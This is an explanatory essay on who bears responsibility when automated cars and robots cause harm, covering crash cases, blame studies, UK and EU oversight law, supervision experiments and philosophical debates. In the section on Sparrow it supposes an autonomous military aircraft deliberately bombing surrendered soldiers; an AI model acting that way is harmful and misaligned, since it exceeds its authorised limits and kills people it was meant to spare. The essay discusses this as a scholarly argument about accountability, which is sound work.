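The way blame fell in Tempe closely fits her description. Vasquez was the only person convicted. She had no say in the one-second pause, the disabled Volvo brakes or the removal of her colleague, and the people who made those decisions faced no charges. Vasquez's degree of control is harder to fit to the term. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to fly the aircraft, whereas Vasquez was looking away from the road and could have prevented the death by doing her job.

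One reply is that Uber had given Vasquez a job people do badly. The NTSB cited research in several industries showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its human monitor is to notice when it fails. On that view, Uber should have expected some of its drivers to stop watching, and it had already caught 18 of them using phones. I would not say this excuses Vasquez, and Elish's idea does not require it to, but it means that her conviction accounts for only part of what caused the death.

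The Florida verdict partly reverses the pattern of blaming the nearest human. The jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on the company, but it also blamed Tesla for how it had designed and sold the system, and it ordered only Tesla to pay punitive damages. McGee had more control over his car's behavior than Vasquez had, since he had overridden its speed limit, so under that pattern Tesla should have faced lighter consequences than Uber did.

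But the two results come from different branches of law. A civil jury can divide fault into percentages, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Plaintiffs also have more reason to sue a company with money than a driver. Uber might have fared as badly as Tesla if Herzberg's family had gone to trial.

### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine.

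In stories where the main driver was driving correctly until the second driver intervened and caused the death, participants blamed the second driver more than the main driver, whether the second driver was a human or a machine. In stories where the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was the main driver.

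Tempe and Key Largo both belong to the second group. The researchers warned that if juries blame the machine less whenever a human has also made a mistake, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers, and governments may need to set safety rules themselves. The Florida jury assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver, which is consistent with their finding, but its $200 million penalty was not lenient. Jurors hear days of evidence about a company's decisions, whereas the study's participants read a brief story with no information about strikeouts or marketing.

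Later experiments only partly agree. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to react. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. The findings are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it alone fails but shift blame to the human when the human has also made a mistake. Neither study repeated the original experiment exactly, so that explanation is still a guess.

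### Britain moves responsibility by statute

Britain has chosen to settle much of this before a crash happens. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows a plan the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended in 2022. It lets ministers authorize a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road, ready to intervene. A Level 2 system such as Autopilot fails that test because its driver has to keep watching.

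Each authorized car must have an "authorized self-driving entity," a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so they cannot be charged with speeding, or with careless driving if the car hits a cyclist. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

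When the car approaches something it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the user to take over within a set period. The user keeps the immunity until that period ends or the user takes control. After that, the user is legally the driver, even if they have not touched the wheel. The car must give the user enough time to take over safely. It must also be able to respond safely if the user does not take over, for example by stopping.

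Under a transition demand, the driver no longer has to watch constantly and must only respond to one clear signal, which is much more reasonable to ask of a person. But someone who has been reading for an hour may take the wheel promptly and still not know what the cars around him are doing, and he is answerable for his driving from that moment.

The company does not simply take over the driver's criminal liability. Regulators can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorization, and it commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. It is therefore possible that no one will stand trial for a death that would have led to a prosecution if a human had been driving. Compensation is simpler because, under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

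The 2024 Act would have protected neither Vasquez nor McGee, because both had a duty to watch the road. The Act also prohibits companies from using marketing that gives drivers the impression that an unauthorized car can drive itself, and this rule is more relevant to McGee.

The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so a private motorist in December 2026 cannot rely on the user-in-charge immunity and is still the driver. The government brought forward permits for driverless taxi and bus services, aiming to start pilots in spring 2026. The insurance rules in the 2018 Act have been in force since 2021, but they help only victims of cars that the government has formally recognized as automated.

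### No driver, but a helper far away

A driverless taxi has no one on board who can be held responsible for its driving, but people still help it remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, says that its remote helpers do not steer. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a lane closed by traffic cones, it sends them video and a question. A helper might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a route, and the software decides how to use the answer. This is called remote assistance. In remote driving, a form of teleoperation, a human controls the steering and brakes, so a slow or broken connection is much more dangerous.

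One helper can serve many cars because each car needs help only occasionally. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, and the company reported about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 percent, 20 cars would keep a helper busy for 60 percent of a shift. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At the same 3 percent, 43 cars would need more than one helper's full attention, so Waymo's cars must need help less often or for less time.

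An average also doesn't show peaks in demand for help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. Helpers could not answer quickly enough, and cars stopped in the road. A helper who can handle 43 cars on an ordinary day may fall far behind when all 43 have the same problem at once.

California already required companies testing driverless cars to keep a communication link with a remote operator. Since July 1, 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has also required companies operating driverless cars to give emergency services a dedicated telephone line and fit the cars with two-way voice communication. If emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it must pass the instruction to the cars within two minutes. The law also lets police send the company a notice when one of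 its cars breaks a traffic rule. These notices address cases like one in San Bruno in September 2025, when police stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket.

In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed broader rules that cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. Federal requirements focus on crashes. NHTSA's standing order, amended in June 2025, still requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, but it does not limit how many cars one person may assist.

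Remote helpers make mistakes too. Brad Templeton reported in Forbes that in January 2024 a helper wrongly cleared a Waymo car to enter a San Francisco junction against a red light, and an approaching moped rider lost control and fell. If such a rider were injured, they could claim against the helper's employer for the helper's carelessness, or against Waymo for software that followed a bad instruction even though the car's cameras could detect the red light. Either claim would be against a company and, as with the robots in China, the company holds the records.

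## How well people supervise robots, and what the law asks of them

Safety drivers, remote helpers and surgeons who approve a robot's plan must notice problems in time and be able to act on them. European law will soon require the makers of many machines to give supervisors the information and controls they need to do this. Experiments suggest that people can still supervise poorly even when they try hard, which is more difficult for a law to correct.

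### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The current rule on supervision, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

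The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behavior.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
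5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Detecting faults is the hardest of these to guarantee, because a person who knows a machine's limits well can still miss the moment it reaches one. The power to reverse an output is less useful for robots than for software that makes recommendations, because a bank employee can reverse a computer's refusal of a loan but nobody can reverse a collision. Supervisors of robots therefore depend heavily on the power to stop the machine. Stopping it in a "safe state" matters because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

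The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of it. A regulator can check whether the manual contains a warning, but can hardly check whether a supervisor keeps it in mind while working. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises the difficulty of enforcing this requirement. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. Even if a provider designs a clear screen, the deployer decides how many screens one person watches and for how long.

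Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026, the European Union relaxed the Act's general rule on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy." They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

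### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has more specific rules for robots that travel by themselves, such as driverless forklifts. It calls them autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. The "supervisory function" is the device a supervisor uses to check on such a machine from a distance, receive information or alerts, and give it limited orders.

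The supervisor must receive enough information for a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. The machine must also alert the supervisor to any dangerous or unforeseen situation, present or imminent, that requires intervention.

The supervisor may act remotely only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Someone who steers a machine by remote control is a driver under the Regulation, and separate rules apply. For instance, a remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or an expected signal does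 not arrive in time.

An autonomous machine must also carry out its own safety functions when the supervisor gives it an order. If a supervisor restarts a forklift without noticing a worker in front of it, the forklift should therefore not run the worker over. The machine must work inside an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

These rules require less concentration from a supervisor than Uber required of its test driver in Tempe, because supervision need not be continuous and the machine must alert the supervisor when something goes wrong. This safeguard is limited because a machine can raise an alert only about a danger it recognizes, and Uber's software recognized the danger too late for an alert to help. The rules on the supervisory function also do not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

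### How the Digital Omnibus separated the two laws

Until July 2026, a machine with an AI safety component was due to come under both laws. EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The manufacturer could have faced one assessment for the AI and another for the whole machine.

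The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and risk management. The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, most of which had been due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

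| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function | January 20, 2027 |
| Article 14, for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 14, for high-risk AI in products still directly under the Act, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By August 2, 2028 |

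In December 2026, therefore, none of these rules applies yet. A surgical robot with a high-risk AI component will come under Article 14, while a warehouse robot will come under whatever requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says the change reorganizes manufacturers' obligations, but notes that its effectiveness will depend on exactly what the new requirements say. For about a year and a half, autonomous machines in Europe will need a supervisory function but will not have to meet any equivalent of Article 14.

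The AI requirements will not apply to many robots. They cover AI only if it is a safety component of a machine or the machine itself, and only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A program that assigns crates to robots would normally be exempt, but one that determines whether an aisle is clear would not.

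Older designs also have an advantage where the AI Act applies directly. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A surgical robot that reaches the market in July 2028 could remain outside Article 14 for years, as long as its design does not change significantly.

### Checking a robot's work

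In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people can catch a robot's mistakes. They studied social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. They recruited 44 students in Berlin to search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, and analyzed the results of 42.

One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm called Panda appeared to have already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The students saw Panda move a camera over some boards before they began and then heard it working behind a partition, but the researchers had set all the marks in advance.

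Everyone saw the same 320 pictures in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student examined and for how long. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (85 percent), while those who worked after Panda found 3.30 (66 percent).

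The students working after Panda appeared to work as hard as the others. Both groups examined around 90 percent of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. Both reported that they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after Panda kept moving the square but thought less about what it showed. They compare this with a study of airline pilots in which most looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

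An employer or inspector who measured time spent and area covered would have found nothing wrong with these students' work. A supervisor can therefore lack the first of Article 14's abilities, monitoring the system well enough to detect faults, without the usual records showing it. Knowing about automation bias is not an obvious remedy, since all the students had a background in human factors, the field that studies such problems, and many had presumably heard of the bias.

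The result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The researchers had predicted that direction, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also based on only five defects per person. Cymek and colleagues call for a replication with a larger sample.

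The students would not have done better without the robot. Panda correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place and added 3.3 of their own, each student and robot together found about 98 percent of all defects, compared with about 80 percent for students working alone. The robot made the students check less thoroughly, but it left them far fewer defects to find. The less thorough checking would matter more if a single missed defect could kill someone.

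### Following a robot in an evacuation

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a different failure, in which people obey a robot they have good reason to doubt. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot entered the wrong room first and turned in circles.

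Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* reproduces an account of an experiment in which researchers filled a hallway with artificial smoke while volunteers were in a room with the door closed. The smoke set off an alarm. The volunteers then saw a robot, lit with red lights, standing in the smoke and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it rather than leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

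In smaller follow-up trials, the researchers made the robot's failures more obvious. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another variation, the robot pointed toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

According to AFCEA, the researchers suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The volunteers, who were in a university building, may instead have assumed that no experiment would put them in real danger and that the experimenters wanted them to follow the robot. The realistic smoke makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

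The experiment bears on the fourth ability, disregarding a system's output, though it does not directly test Article 14 because none of the volunteers was supervising the robot. Every volunteer could have walked past the robot, and half had seen it make mistakes. Having that option did not help them, because they were in an unfamiliar building and had little other information. A supervisor who knows the warehouse and has authority over its robots is in a better position, though time pressure would affect her too.

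### Who feels responsible, and who feels in control

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Pamela Hinds, Teresa Roberts and Hank Jones studied how a robot's appearance and rank affect the people working with it. Participants collected and sorted parts with a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot, introduced as their subordinate, equal or supervisor. They took more responsibility for the task with the machinelike robot than with the humanlike one, especially when the machinelike robot was their subordinate.

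Hinds and colleagues concluded that machinelike robots suit work in which the robot may be unreliable and people need to keep feeling responsible. By that reasoning, a company that gives its warehouse robots faces and calls them teammates may be weakening its supervisors' sense of responsibility. However, the researchers measured responsibility mainly by what people reported. People may need to feel responsible to supervise well, but the Berlin students reported feeling responsible and still missed a third of the robot's errors, so the feeling is poor evidence of good supervision.

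A supervisor also has to feel that stopping the machine is up to her. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues studied people's sense of control in *Attribution of Intentional Agency Towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency* (2020). Participants watched a balloon inflate on a screen and could stop it before it burst. They lost points for stopping it and more points if it burst. They played some rounds alone and others with Cozmo, a small toy robot that could also stop the balloon. After each round they rated how much control they had felt over the outcome.

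People reported less control when the robot Cozmo was there, even over outcomes they had produced themselves. A mechanical air pump in the robot's place did not have this effect, so the cause was probably the belief that something else might act, not just the presence of a machine. This complicates the supervision of robots with good safety systems, because a supervisor who knows that a forklift is supposed to brake by itself has a reason to wait and see whether it does. However, only points were at stake in the experiment, and a weaker feeling of control does not necessarily make a person slower to press a stop button.

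### What later research adds

Social loafing with robots has not appeared in every experiment. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people worked alone, beside a human or beside a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. Output and errors did not differ, although participants with a robot partner reported the least effort. Slack work is immediately visible when someone fills bags, but not when they search for a rare defect, which is closer to most supervision.

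The partner's reliability seems to matter a great deal. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a 2024 paper about pairs of human inspectors, notes that earlier research found no loafing with moderately reliable partners, and that a poor partner can make people work harder. In a study that Cymek and colleagues cite, people double-checked chemical products that an almost faultless colleague had already checked. They checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who did the whole check alone.

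This fits the research on reliable automation that the NTSB cited after the Tempe crash. It also affects one of the AI Act's safeguards. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act until two competent people have separately confirmed the match, with an exception for some police and border uses. If "separately" still allows one person to see the other's answer first, the second check may add little.

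The evacuation result does not fit the same pattern, because those volunteers followed a robot they had seen fail. Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's collaborators, still reported in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. The two findings are compatible if people judge fairly well how far to trust a robot when they have time and their own means of checking, but rely on it when they have neither. No single experiment has tested that explanation in both situations.

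### Four conditions, and one supervisor with twenty robots

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when oversight works. They start from the aim of reducing risk, and conclude that a supervisor is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
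- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

The employee at the warehouse desk, now responsible for twenty robots, has causal power if her stop button works and the robot can stop before it hits anyone. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options," such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's interventions. They count stopping a whole production line as a real option, even if it is unattractive.

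Epistemic access is harder to achieve. Suppose she looks at each robot's camera in turn for five seconds. A danger becomes visible four seconds before a collision, and she and the robot together need two seconds to react and stop, so she must look at the right robot at some point in the first two seconds after the danger appears. Her five-second look overlaps those two seconds if it begins within a certain seven-second span, and a full round of N robots takes 5 × N seconds. For two or more robots, her chance of looking in time is therefore 7 / (5 × N).

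| Robots | Attention per robot in an hour | Length of a full round | Chance of looking in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | Continuous | 100% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 25 seconds | 28% |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 50 seconds | 14% |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 100 seconds | 7% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 150 seconds | 5% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that she never takes a break and recognizes danger as soon as she looks. The circuit-board experiment suggests that she would sometimes look straight at a danger without noticing it. Nobody can protect a courier from twenty robots by watching them in turn, so she needs alerts of the kind the Machinery Regulation requires, and the robots need to stop by themselves when a danger develops within seconds.

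Alerts help a supervisor only when there are few of them. If each robot sent two alerts an hour and she needed ninety seconds to resolve each alert, twenty robots would fill her entire hour. With ten robots, close to half the alerts would arrive while she was dealing with another one. A company can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold for sending them, but then it relies more on the robots to judge what is dangerous.

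The opposite problem, having too little to do, can weaken a supervisor's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. They consider such oversight ineffective even if she means well. The supervisor's intentions can also conflict with her other duties. If her bonus depends on the number of crates delivered, every stop costs her money. If she must write a report after each stop, she may hesitate when she cannot prove that a stop is necessary.

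Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A supervisor who lacks one of them is ineffective and, for the same reason, not morally to blame. Their account explains why the moral crumple zone is unfair. They warn against treating their definition as a legal one, so a court may still find such a supervisor negligent.

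The definition does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. The researchers left this open on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions program need different amounts. That is reasonable in a theory, but a warehouse manager has to choose a number of robots. Of these conditions, Article 14 best covers knowledge and the power to intervene. Its clause on automation bias touches on self-control, but the five abilities it lists do not include freedom from boredom, exhaustion or conflicting targets.

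### Oversight as a formality

Some critics think that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement makes matters worse by letting a government agency adopt a flawed system because a human will supposedly catch its errors, and then blame the human when an error gets through.

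*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the phrase "human in the loop" and compares its use with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its concern for the environment. The phrase reassures people without specifying what the human sees, when the human can intervene, or whether intervening changes anything. The law can encourage this, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing." An organization may therefore benefit from adding a person to the process, even one who contributes little.

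Wilson and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI working together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Working together reduced performance when the AI was better than the human and improved it when the human was better. The circuit-board experiment is a partial exception, since Panda outperformed the students and the pair still did better than either alone. This is probably because Panda never marked a sound component as faulty, so the students could mostly add to its work and had little reason to undo it.

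Their criticism is aimed at software that makes decisions about people. They accept that robots are different because there is a real loop: sensors send information to a controller, which sends commands to motors, and a human can join that circuit as an operator or supervisor. But they distinguish a loop that only informs a person from one through which the person controls the machine, and a robot company can blur that distinction as easily as a software company. A supervisor with twenty video feeds and a seven percent chance of looking in time is nominally well informed but has very little control.

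Green's argument therefore applies to robots in a narrower form. If a robot would be too dangerous without a supervisor, regulators should not accept it with one unless someone has shown that the supervisor can prevent the danger. The Machinery Regulation largely follows this principle by requiring the machine to perform its own safety functions, but tests of cars that depend entirely on a safety driver depart from it.

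The reply to the critics is that poor oversight often results from poor design, and that designers and employers can improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems. Encountering such errors in training can help people recognize similar ones later. In some tasks, accuracy improved when the software offered a short list of likely answers and let a person choose whenever the list had more than one entry. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the overall evidence is mixed and that the benefits of training are inconsistent.

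In a virtual-reality experiment published in October 2026, Coroiu and colleagues asked people to give feedback on how a robot moved around them. Feedback that people volunteered matched how safe they felt better than feedback the system prompted. The experiment was about training robots, not stopping them, but it suggests that workers should be able to report an uncomfortable movement at once instead of waiting for a scheduled survey.

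Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before they rely on it. His opponents, who believe that oversight can be improved, should be willing to supply that evidence. A warehouse could stage harmless faults at unexpected times and count how many the supervisor catches. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A supervisor who caught 29 staged faults in a row would give her employer 95 percent confidence that she catches at least nine in ten, provided the staged faults resembled the real ones.

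Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they do. The Commission still has to write the corresponding rules for machinery. It could require manufacturers to test how well people supervise their robots and to publish the results, along with the number of robots each person was watching.

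## Partner or instrument: the argument over who is responsible

Sterz and colleagues hold that an ineffective supervisor is not morally to blame for a robot's harm. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone else is. Some think that learning machines cause harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Others reply that a human is still responsible, but they disagree about whether the robot is that human's junior partner or instrument.

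### Why there might be no one to blame

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A machine's operating manual specifies how the machine behaves, which gives the user control and passes responsibility from the maker to the user. A person who burns down a house while using a candle is to blame because everyone knows how candles work, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame because no user expects that.

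A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no steering command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake need not be a defect. Supervision often doesn't solve the problem, because people use such machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

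In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers would be unfair, because they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong target, and they cannot control what it learns, just as parents cannot control their grown-up children. The commander ordered the mission, and armies hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Blaming the machine makes sense only if it can be punished, which in Sparrow's view requires that it can suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He was writing about future machines, though, and accepted that existing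 autonomous weapons were still comparable to artillery.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. Insurance or strict liability can compensate the victim. Deserved punishment requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the engineers of a learning robot may be guilty of none of these. Yet experiments suggest that people who see a harm want to find a culprit and punish him as he deserves. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He admits that a strict believer in deserved punishment would see no gap, because no guilty person is escaping. But he worries that the public may settle on a scapegoat, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone, or lose faith in the courts.

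### Nyholm's reply: the robot as a supervised partner

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves randomly is responsible for the harm it does. A responsibility gap could arise only if the machine acted independently enough to come between the person and the harm. He therefore asks what kind of agency robots have, and ranks several kinds by sophistication.

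| Kind of agency | What the agent does | Does an automated car have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues a goal in response to its surroundings | Yes, it uses its sensors to reach a destination |
| Principled | Pursues the goal within rules | Yes, it follows traffic rules |
| Supervised | Does so while an authority can stop it or take control | Yes, a driver can take over or engineers can update it |
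| Responsible | Understands criticism, and defends or changes its conduct in response | No |

Nyholm thinks that whether a supervised agent acts alone or together with its supervisor depends on whose goal it is pursuing. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, the two are acting together, even if the child does all the raking. A self-driving car's passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the rules it follows, so Nyholm classes its driving as a collaboration in which humans hold the higher rank.

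He then asks who is responsible when an adult and a child rob a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea, the child carries the gun and does most of the work, and the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. The adult is plainly responsible. In the same way, Nyholm argues, a driver who watches a car on autopilot and would take over if needed is responsible for how it drives. If the maker monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the maker prefers, responsibility points toward the maker. To find the responsible person in other cases, he suggests asking:

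- Who is supervising the car?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences about driving does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe what it does on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

Ownership and people's roles also affect who is responsible. Nyholm limits the argument to robots that people can stop or update, and accepts that real responsibility gaps might appear with other robots.

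That limit excludes more cases than it seems to, because a driver without time to react cannot really stop the car. Updates are also a weak form of control, because an update made after a crash may prevent the next one but gives nobody control over the first. The maker's responsibility for the first crash has to come from its decision to release the earlier version.

### Köhler's objection: acting together takes a shared intention

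The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that robots have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in each example, but he denies that the human and the robot are acting together. Two friends on a walk are acting together in a way that two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not, and philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that the friends share an intention.

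Some theories of shared intention rule out robots immediately. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other, which a car cannot do. John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological state. Köhler therefore tests the partnership claim against Michael Bratman's theory, which gives it the best chance. Suppose Anna and Ben are driving home. On Bratman's theory, they share an intention to do so if three conditions hold:

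1. Anna intends that they drive home, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
3. All this is common knowledge between them: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Two people's plans fit together if they can carry out both. If Anna wants to take the highway and Ben wants to stop for milk, one trip can satisfy them both, but not if Ben insists on taking back roads all the way.

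If an automated car takes Ben's place, Anna intends to use the car to get home, and the car, so far as it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home for the car to do its job. Condition 1 therefore fails, and so do the other two, which build on it.

A defender of Nyholm could reply that Bratman's theory describes cooperation between equals, whereas a car takes orders. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of the theory, under which Anna can have authority over Ben. She intends him to adopt her orders as part of his plans and change any plans that conflict with them, Ben intends to do so, and both know this. Authority changes how their plans come to fit together, but they must still share the intention to drive home, so the car still fails condition 1. Shapiro prefers a weaker requirement, that both parties accept a shared plan,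 but a car can do its job without accepting one.

The objection refutes the claim that supervision plus a human goal is enough for acting together. It leaves open whether engineers could build a robot that does share an intention, and Köhler does not deny that they could. If Nyholm used "collaboration" more loosely, to mean that one party does the work and the other directs it, then a farmer would collaborate with his plow horse, and calling this collaboration would no longer explain why the farmer is responsible for the damage the horse does.

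### The robot as a working animal

Köhler himself argues that the human uses the robot as an instrument. He thinks the robot can be an instrument and also an agent, because people have long used agents that are not responsible for what they do. Dogs find drugs and guard buildings, horses carry riders and cats catch mice. When a police dog bites the wrong person, people ask what its trainer and handler did.

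People who train and handle police dogs have recognized duties. Someone who sells dogs to the police must train them well enough for the work, make sure a handler can control them, and tell the buyer about their dangers. The handler must know the risks, keep the dog away from bystanders, and not treat it in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler would give robot makers and users corresponding duties. A maker must train and test the robot, build in safety measures, and leave people enough control. A user must protect bystanders and avoid modifications that increase the danger. He thinks these duties should be stricter than those for animals, since people have more control over how a robot turns out.

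In Taylor, the Washington court enforced the duty to tell the buyer about dangers, so part of this scheme is already law for surgical robots. Köhler also sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine with no agency at all if each carries a five percent chance of hurting a bystander. If he is right, how much agency robots have matters far less to responsibility than Matthias, Sparrow and Nyholm suppose.

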